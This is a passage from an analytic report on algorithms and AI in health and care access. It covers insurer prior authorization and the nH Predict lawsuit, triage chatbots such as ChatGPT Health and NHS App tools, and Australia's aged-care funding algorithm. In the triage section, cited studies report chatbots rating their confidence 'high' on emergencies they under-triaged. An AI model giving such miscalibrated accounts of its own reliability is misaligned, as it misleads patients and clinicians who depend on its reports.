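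Even if insurers published a single accuracy figure, it would not be enough to show whether a system decides well. If 93% of requests meet the criteria, software that approves everything is 93% accurate. Suppose a language model judges 2,000 such requests and is right 95% of the time, both for those that meet the criteria and for those that don't. It wrongly fails 93 of the 1,860 requests that meet the criteria and correctly fails 133 of the 140 that don't, so about 41% of the requests it fails should pass. A reviewer who trusted every draft refusal because the model was "95% accurate" would refuse 93 requests that should have been approved.

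CVS ran one of the few tests with detailed public results. It trained a statistical model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on requests from late 2018 and early 2019. CVS counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought should be denied. With the model set to maximise savings, the mistake rate for Medicare Advantage requests was 1.5%, and CVS estimated a net gain of about $3.6 million. With the model set to maximise automatic approvals, the rate rose to 2.1%, and the estimated gain became a loss of more than $400,000.

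These percentages don't show how many patients the model left waiting even though a reviewer would have approved them. CVS also used its own staff's judgments as the correct answers. If staff had wrongly refused a type of patient in the past, CVS would have counted the model's approval of a similar patient as a mistake.

A good test of a language model would avoid both problems. Independent clinicians would first decide a set of realistic cases, including some with missing or contradictory notes. The testers would then report wrongful approvals, wrongful refusals and unnecessary referrals separately. They would also need to test the model and policy in use, since a result for an older model may not apply to its replacement.

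### How a prediction could become a limit

The best-known dispute over these systems concerns nH Predict, a statistical tool from naviHealth. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a Becker's report, quotes Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, as saying that naviHealth is not generative AI. nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. It also estimates how much their condition will improve, how much therapy they will need and where they are likely to go next.

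Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in spring 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage, even when the patients' own doctors disagreed.

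A prediction of how much care a patient will need is a poor limit on that care, even when the prediction is accurate. A 2019 naviHealth document appears to project that a patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on similar patients. Suppose that five similar patients had needed 10, 12, 14, 18 and 29 days, which average 16.6. If the insurer stopped paying after day 17, two of the five would lose care they needed, one losing a day and the other 12, even though the forecast was exactly right on average. According to the lawyer for the patient in the document, naviHealth did issue a denial on day 17. This is what we would expect if staff treated the forecast as a limit, but one case can't show how often that happened.

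Potter, a longtime critic of insurers, also cites an internal target first reported by the news site STAT. In 2023, naviHealth reportedly aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the reporting is right, the target gave staff an incentive to make stays match the projections. For a single stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so the company may have measured the target across many patients. Even then, a care coordinator whose patients had stayed longer than projected on average would have had a reason to end other stays early.

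UnitedHealth denies that the system works this way. In a 2023 statement reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the company described nH Predict as a guide to the help a patient may need and said it was "not used to make coverage determinations". UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that around 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. It says the coordinators refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

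According to the same filing, coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the company says the final schedule depends on their clinical judgment. The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior-authorization reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before then.

### What the Senate figures show

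The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The breakdown by facility makes it harder to blame nH Predict alone for the increase in post-acute denials.

| Year | UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospital | UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospital | Humana, skilled nursing | CVS, skilled nursing |
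|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold. Its denial rates for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals also rose, by 28 and 30 percentage points, but UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth doesn't use the nH Predict tool for those hospitals. Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests suggests that these hospitals account for about two fifths of the additional denials. If the company is right about where it uses the tool, something other than nH Predict must have driven much of the increase.

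Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing requests was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

The date separating "before" from "after" is also uncertain. The Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, but the company said in a court filing that some of naviHealth's work for its plans began in July 2019. More importantly, the table covers requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about decisions to end stays that had already begun. If nH Predict caused coordinators to cut those stays short, the effect wouldn't appear in these figures.

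The Senate staff called the data troubling "regardless of whether" the denials resulted from predictive technology or human discretion. They concluded more broadly that insurers were targeting an expensive kind of care to make money. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. That year UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home care as in 2021. The company attributed the growth to new approval requirements, a change in Medicare's billing period and patients' preference for home care. The data don't show how many of these patients had first asked for a place in a facility.

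### The Lokken case

The plaintiffs' November 2023 complaint includes the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the 90% rate is based on about two denials in every thousand, and we can infer little from it about the rest. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, in which case the error rate for all denials would be lower than 90%.

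In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed part of the lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare's use of AI (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair insurance practices (Bloomberg Government, *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules*, 2025). Two contract claims survived. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing (DLA Piper, *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed*, 2025).

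The surviving claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that the company broke this promise, but not necessarily that Lokken or anyone else needed more care under Medicare's rules.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. It must also hand over performance reviews and pay records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care, which should help show whether staff faced pressure to follow the predictions. But the company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code,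 so the plaintiffs can't test its accuracy for themselves.

The court deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. As part of its reason for ordering disclosure, it cited the Senate report as confirming that denials more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, but it did not rule that the tool caused the increase.

By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't receive the human review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can protect prices filed with a regulator from this kind of claim. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised it more than a year too late.

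On September 1, a magistrate judge allowed the new defence and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. At that point the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the allegations were true.

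### Letting the machine approve but never deny

All three insurers told the Senate staff that their automation could only approve requests, and that anything it didn't approve went to a human. WISeR follows a similar rule. This prevents one serious harm, because a person has a chance to catch a misread note before it leads to a refusal. The only mistakes the software can make alone are wrongful approvals, which the payer has a reason to look for because they cost it money.

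The rule doesn't determine how many requests the software approves. CVS's savings-maximising setting approved a request automatically only if the expected saving in staff time exceeded the expected cost of a mistaken approval:

**reviewer's cost > chance that a reviewer would deny × cost of the care**

In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatic approval would save it about $76 per hospital or facility request, while each denial saved it about $11,000. With those averages, a system that minimized CVS's expected costs would approve a request automatically only if the chance of denial on review was below about 0.7%. A patient with a 98% chance of approval would still have to wait for review, because approving her request automatically would cost CVS an expected $220 to save $76. This calculation leaves out the burden of the wait on the patient.

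Patients who need expensive care are the least likely to benefit from automation. At the end of 2022, CVS projected that it would automatically approve 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of those about facility admission or length of stay.

When approvals cost less to process, payers can also afford to require them more often. In January 2019, CVS expected requests in the division that covered its Medicare Advantage members to grow by 16% that year, while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. In 2022, CVS shelved a plan to reduce the number of requests because the company would lose too much in savings. If a payer adds requirements as fast as it automates approvals, patients may wait as long overall, even though each simple request takes less time.

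The software can also influence decisions that people make. When UnitedHealthcare tested its auto authorization model, reviews became faster and the denial rate rose. The company attributed the rise to evidence against treatment that the original reviewers had missed. If that is right, some patients may have avoided harmful care. But the denial rate would also rise if the tool searched more thoroughly for reasons to refuse than for reasons to approve, even if every fact it found was true. Independent clinicians would have to judge the same files without knowing what the tool had found to show which explanation is correct.

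At CVS, reviewers could see the software's recommendations on cases it hadn't approved, although the company said it didn't direct them to read those notes. In the Stanford HAI brief, Mello and her colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which insurers would attest that a medical professional assesses each complex request without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. Reviews would then lose some of the time savings from AI. UnitedHealthcare found that another tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence, shortened each review by six to ten minutes. Spending another ten minutes of a clinician's time seems justified when a refusal could send a frail patient home too early.

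Even that rule wouldn't cover every way software can influence a denial. If nH Predict leads a coordinator to schedule a review for day 16 instead of day 23, the patient could lose coverage a week earlier, even though the doctor who makes the decision never sees the prediction. An insurer could test for this by having coordinators set review dates without the tool for a random group of patients, then comparing that group's lengths of stay and hospital readmissions with those of other patients.

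## How triage bots decide who sees a clinician

At a patient's first contact with a health service, a triage bot has to judge how urgent the problem is before anyone has examined the patient or decided what they need. It relies mostly on what the patient tells it, and its answer can determine whether they see a clinician at all. In prior authorization, a clinician has usually examined the patient and decided what they need before the request reaches the insurer.

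### From a description to a destination

Suppose a woman writes that she has had a bad headache since this morning and feels sick. The bot matches her description to a problem it can handle, then asks follow-up questions, such as whether the pain came on suddenly. It uses her answers to estimate how urgently she needs care, then directs her to self-care at home, a pharmacy, a GP (family doctor) or an emergency department. A headache that reaches full strength within seconds can signal bleeding around the brain. If no question brings out that detail, the bot may send her to a pharmacy, however much medical knowledge it has.

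NHS 111, England's national service for urgent medical advice, uses a fixed tree of questions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes its algorithms as deterministic, so the same answers always lead to the same result. An investigator can therefore trace which branch sent a patient the wrong way. But patients whose problem doesn't fit any of the options have to choose the nearest one. When information is limited, NHS 111 may manage the risk by sending people to more urgent care than they need.

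Newer systems adapt to the patient. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a tool that changes its follow-up questions according to earlier answers and can ask for photos. A bot built on a language model can understand "my head's splitting" without a menu of symptoms, and can ask about details its designers didn't anticipate. But its developers can't check every possible conversation in advance, because the conversations aren't scripted.

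Some AI triage tools also consider the capacity of local services, according to Shaw and colleagues. This is sensible for choosing between two pharmacies, but risky if it affects the urgency estimate. The same headache could then count as less urgent on a busy Monday than on a quiet Wednesday. If the bot estimates urgency before looking for a free appointment, managers can see a shortage in the waiting times. *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, an interview study with Swedish clinicians, concludes that competing organisational priorities and oversimplified questions can both compromise digital triage.

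### How cautious a bot should be

Over-triage means sending someone to more urgent care than they need, and under-triage means sending them to less. A bot that never under-triaged anyone would have to send almost everyone to hospital, so designers must decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other.

Let *p* be the chance that a patient has a serious illness. Let C_over be the cost of an unneeded referral and C_miss the cost of a missed case. If the bot refers the patient to higher care, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over, because the referral is wasted only if the patient isn't seriously ill. If it doesn't refer them, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Referral is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as:

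**refer if *p* > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)**

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as an unneeded referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/51 (about 2%) chance that they need a clinician. If the operator counts only a tenth of the harm from a missed case, the ratio falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 1/6 (about 17%).

For 1,000 patients who each have a 10% chance of serious illness, counting only a tenth of the harm from missed cases reverses the decision. Referring everyone leads to 900 unneeded referrals, for a total loss of 900. Referring no one leads to 100 missed cases, for a true loss of 5,000, but the operator counts only 500, so keeping everyone at home looks better. The patients would see a medical recommendation and would not be told that it depended on how much of the harm to them the operator counted.

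Developers who tune a triage bot on a GP practice's records will tend to undercount the harm from missed cases, even if nobody has decided to value patients less. The practice sees every unneeded appointment in its own diary, but a missed case may turn up at a hospital a week later, at someone else's expense, and the practice may never connect it with the bot's advice.

Unneeded referrals can hurt patients too, so a high threshold doesn't prove self-interest. In *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, practice staff argued that unchecked demand would quickly overwhelm their systems and urgent problems and vulnerable patients would get lost among the requests. If that harm raises C_over from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to almost 6%, even with the full cost of a miss included.

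The formula also works in reverse. A bot that starts referring patients at a risk of *t* is behaving as if a missed case were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as an unneeded referral. This ratio is 49 for a threshold of 2% and about 5 for a threshold of 17%. An auditor who followed up enough patients could estimate the threshold, and doctors and patients could then debate whether the ratio was acceptable.

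A language model doesn't need to have an explicit threshold. How cautious it is depends on its training and on the vendor's instructions, so a vendor could make it less cautious by rewriting a sentence in those instructions.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. It makes the same kind of judgment as a triage bot, but it isn't a gatekeeper because nobody has to use it to reach a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch.

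The study tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical scenarios, each written in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the symptoms down or up, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as poor insurance. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers, and half of the vignettes had two acceptable ones.

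In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), all from four vignettes about two conditions. The conditions were an asthma attack that four doses of an inhaler hadn't relieved and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health didn't under-triage in any of 128 responses. The 52% is therefore evidence of a weakness in emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing, but we can't treat it as the failure rate for emergencies in general.

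ChatGPT Health also over-triaged patients, recommending too much care in 65% of responses for those who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. When an appointment within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department were both acceptable, it chose the appointment 73% of the time.

Comments from friends or family mattered less than the paper's summary implies. In borderline cases, a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed responses from 3.3% to 13.3%, but remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. Some remarks were falsely alarming and others falsely reassuring. Of the 40 changed answers in borderline cases, 21 moved towards less urgent care. Most of the answers that changed after a remark stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

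A more worrying result concerned suicide risk, in a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone is safe, so an irrelevant detail apparently kept the banner from appearing.

One possible remedy is to pass a case to a human whenever the bot is unsure, but this works only if the bot reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each triage decision, and about 96% of the ratings were "high". The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence "high" in every one, so referring low-confidence cases to a clinician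 would have caught none of them.

### What changes when the format changes

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the ChatGPT Health test resembled an exam. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers ran the original 60 vignettes on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. The table shows how many of 12 responses sent each emergency patient to the emergency department. Two language models classified the advice in the free answers, and the table gives both counts where they differ.

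| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Every free answer that counted as under-triage still told the patient to see a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A clinician reviewed two of the answers to the symptom-only emergencies and considered both safe. The clinician also didn't share the original study's view that the asthma cases had to go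 to the emergency department.

The effect of the answer format has no consistent direction. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case that language models had generated under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how they scored it. They also tested the models directly rather than the ChatGPT Health product, so their results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problems. ChatGPT Health had made one error on the four emergencies in their basic wording, which suggests much of the 52% came from the other variants.

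This criticism is stronger for an adviser than for a gatekeeper. An adviser can give a conditional plan and leave the patient to carry it out, but a bot that books appointments has to turn "today, or the emergency department if your ketones are high" into a single destination, which is much like choosing a letter. The bot should be able to ask about the ketones first, though. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers, which would be closer to what a gatekeeper does.

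### When patients describe their own symptoms

A vignette gives the model a tidy account written by someone with medical training, whereas real patients have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios, and asked them to choose among five options from self-care to an ambulance and to name the conditions they were worried about. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

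Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right option 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right option in less than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing where to go, and worse at identifying conditions.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. Second, many participants failed to pick out the correct suggestion from those the model offered. The models also made errors. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,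 and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

If a bot controls access, the second loss largely disappears, because the bot can book the appointment without relying on the patient to interpret its advice. The first loss remains and may do more harm, because a patient who suspects the bot has misunderstood can't ignore it.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, but they don't always ask for them. In tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, only 37% of the free answers asked the patient a question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Vendors also can't establish how well a model works with people by having another language model play the patient. In Bean and colleagues' study, the simulated patients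 did better than people did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

Sociologists use "candidacy" for the process by which people come to see themselves as needing care and persuade a service to agree. Dakin, Rybczynska-Bunt and colleagues extend the idea to "digital candidacy" in *Access and triage in contemporary general practice*. To count as a candidate, a patient now has to describe their need in a way the system accepts, often with no one there to notice confusion or distress. For example, a man who feels "a weight" on his chest might answer no when a form asks about chest pain. A receptionist who knows him might hear that something is wrong and arrange an appointment, but staff can't spot every patient like him.

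Shaw and colleagues mention other barriers, such as forms that time out, questions in an illogical order, and difficulty seeing the screen or using one's hands. Greaves, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the national rollout of the NHS App in England*, found 25% fewer app registrations in practices serving the most deprived areas. Their figures date from 2019 to 2022, before the app had AI triage, so they show who might be left out but not how the triage tool treats those who use it.

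Some people find a machine easier to approach than a person. Limbic, a British company, makes a chatbot that lets people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression. The chatbot collects their details and symptoms for a clinician to assess. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that didn't, using data on about 129,400 patients from the three months before and after each launch. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, Limbic's summary of the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that referrals rose by 15% in services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. They rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people. Some patients said in their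 feedback that they were glad not to have to talk to a human.

The 2023 preprint's six authors all worked for Limbic. The services weren't randomly assigned, so those that bought the chatbot may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. The very large rise among non-binary people probably starts from a small number. Still, a matched comparison across 28 services is decent evidence that the chatbot encouraged more people to come forward, though it doesn't show whether they got better. Wigmore reports in *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, wants research on whether easier access leads to good treatment and outcomes.

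The result also depends on Limbic's chatbot having added an easy way into a service that people could still enter through their GP. It doesn't support closing the other routes. Doing so would shut out people who don't like typing to a machine and would attract no one new, because those who do like it would already be using the chatbot.

### When the bot controls the appointment

In some English GP practices, software now decides who gets which appointment. Smart Triage, made by Rapid Health, has run on practices' websites since 2023. Digital Health reports in *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* that more than 200 practices and networks with about three million patients use it, and that more than a million patients can reach it through the NHS App. Previously, a request sent through the app typically went to the practice's inbox, and a receptionist or doctor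 dealt with it within 24 hours. With Smart Triage, patients describe their symptoms, get an immediate decision and book the appointment themselves.

Shaw and colleagues write that humans still review the final decisions of AI triage systems, and that fully automated triage isn't widespread in the NHS. Smart Triage looks closer to full automation than that. At the Groves Medical Centre, a practice in south-west London, it allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement, according to MediWorld ME's *Revolutionary AI Smart Triage Transforms Patient Care*. The share of requests made by phone fell from 88% to 18%.

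These figures come from an evaluation covering October 2023 to February 2024. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* reports that the consultancy Unity Insights carried it out and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS innovation body, paid for it. Griffiths's *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (2024) reports that the wait for pre-booked appointments fell from 11 days to three, and that the practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. Same-day appointments fell by 69%.

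Cutting the wait from 11 days to three is a large benefit. Same-day appointments plausibly fell because patients stopped competing for them once they could be seen later in the week, but the software could also have judged some urgent patients to be routine. To find out, evaluators would need to follow up the patients who waited and count how many became seriously ill. The improvements also come from a single practice over five months, so they may not carry over to one with fewer doctors or poorer patients.

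The NHS App's own triage tool has less public evidence behind it. NHS England, which runs the health service, tested it at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. NHS England reports in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and that patients remained as satisfied as before. After the first-year rollout, the agency plans to open the tool to all users of the app by April 2028. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England hasn't said how many patients used the tool, how many simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. A shorter phone queue helps people who still call, but it doesn't show whether the tool sent patients to the right place.

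NHS England has been open about its motive. In March 2026 its director of digital products, Liz Clow, said that "the money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs in the ways the service had used before, as reported in Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. This is a good reason to look for a cheaper way to sort requests, and it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with a medical threshold. But an operator that has to provide the appointments itself has a reason to send too few people to doctors. Bean and colleagues note that companies that make general chatbots may have an incentive to send too many, since caution protects them and someone else provides the appointments.

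NHS England says patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways. It has good reason to keep that promise, since only 49% of respondents to a survey by the Health Foundation, a think tank, were willing to use the app's AI feature. NHS England's *West Midlands GP practices improve access by embracing technology and increasing appointments* (2025) describes a phone line that first steers callers towards an online form. Those who stay on the line hear their place in the queue and can ask for a call back, so they still reach a person.

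At other practices, patients who call still go through the digital system. *Choreographing Triage*, a study of three practices, found that two entered every request, including those made by phone or in person, into a single digital workflow before anyone decided on an appointment. A doctor made the decisions there. But practices can use Smart Triage for patients who phone or walk in, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. A patient could then talk to a receptionist and still have software decide the outcome.

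Unlike a user of ChatGPT Health, a patient whose practice relies on a triage bot may have to get a referral from the bot or find another way to reach a human. A patient directed to a pharmacy also has no formal refusal to appeal, which makes the bot's decision hard to contest. Under-triage is therefore more dangerous in a gatekeeper than in an adviser with the same error rate. The studies of ChatGPT Health and of the public using language models can show what kinds of error to expect, but neither measured what happens to patients who can't go elsewhere.

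Shaw and colleagues at the University of Oxford and RAND Europe are studying AI triage in the NHS and expect to finish by the end of January 2027. They plan to interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and other experts, observe six to eight staff using the tools, and hold five workshops. The study should show much about who struggles with the tools and what extra work they create for staff, but it is too small to measure how often they miss a serious illness. NHS England will have the findings more than a year before it opens the app's triage tool to everyone, which leaves time to change the design or count missed cases first.

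## Automated assessment in benefits offices and tribunals

An assessment for public benefits can determine how much help a person gets for years, whereas a triage bot usually routes someone with a single problem. The assessment software turns answers about a person's life into an eligibility result or a level of support, and the government assigns funding to each level.

Since November 2025, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has determined how much funding older people get from Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for care in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and fills in the tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025) reported that the government insists this process is rule-based and not AI. The national auditor's summary, ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, also describes the algorithm as rules-based.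 That seems accurate, but applicants still have to be assessed through the tool to get funding.

### How answers become a funding level

In papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials describe three layers of calculation. The first measures what the person can do, and the second measures how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a person's case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and support. This layer uses regression equations, which weight each factor according to past data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not these equations.

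Suppose an applicant, Margaret, is 82, has dementia and lives alone. She can walk, wash and dress without help, but she leaves the gas on, takes her pills twice and sometimes goes out at night in her nightdress. She mostly needs supervision.

A made-up scale, much simpler than the real one, shows how Margaret could fail to fit the real scale's categories. An applicant gets two points for each of six daily tasks she can do alone, one for each she needs help with and none for each she can't do. Anyone with ten points or more goes into a low group, which covers levels 1 to 3, and later layers can move people only within their group. Margaret needs help only with cooking, so she scores 11. Her dementia then raises her from level 1 to level 3, the highest level in her group. A neighbour with severe arthritis and a clear mind scores 6 and starts in a higher group, although she is safe alone all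 day.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the system, describes a similar problem in the real tool in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate. The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical independence at the start, so it can steer people with dementia towards low funding before it considers their cognition. The argument is based on the rules and many individual accounts, and the submission does not estimate how many people are affected.

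*Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care, lists annual budgets from November 2025 of A$21,966 for level 3 and A$39,697 for level 5. If Margaret needs level 5 and gets level 3, she loses about A$340 of care a week.

The government may not save money either. The Inspector-General estimates that residential care costs about A$123,000 per person a year. Giving 100 people like Margaret level 3 instead of level 5 saves about A$1.8 million a year if they all stay at home. But each person who moves into residential care for lack of help costs about A$83,000 a year more than level 5 would have. If 18 of the 100 moved, the government would lose money.

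### What the assessor may change

According to HelloCare, official guidance in May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove that power. The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

The day before, the department published a manual that listed the remaining exceptions. Assessors can override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care or help to recover from an illness. They can't change the level of ongoing support at home, even from 3 to 4. The programme is meant to keep people at home, so it seems perverse that an assessor who thinks level 3 would leave Margaret unsafe can override the result to recommend a nursing home, but not to recommend more help at home.

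The minister, Sam Rae, defended the design in February 2026, telling parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He has a point, because the assessor chooses which answers to record and can use any of 11 validated clinical questionnaires on matters such as memory and mobility. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a further change in August 2026 that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment.

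Editing the answers helps if the assessor missed something, but it also tempts the assessor to change correct answers when the result looks wrong. Margaret's assessor could record that she "needs help" with washing because she forgets to do it. That might be a fair reading of the question or a small lie to get her more care. If many assessors change correct answers, the department will also have worse data for improving the algorithm.

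The evidence behind the tool gives some reason to keep a human in charge. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions. It explicitly didn't examine whether the system would perform well enough to work without human decision-makers. It also found that assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

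This doesn't show that the current algorithm undervalues dementia, because the department says it has since revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that no studies show how well the integrated assessment predicts the services people need, and that the errors of the 11 questionnaires compound when the tool combines them. Whether the errors compound depends on how the tool combines the questionnaires. Independent errors partly cancel out in a sum, but if an early layer limits the later ones, an error in it carries through to the result.

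### What review is available

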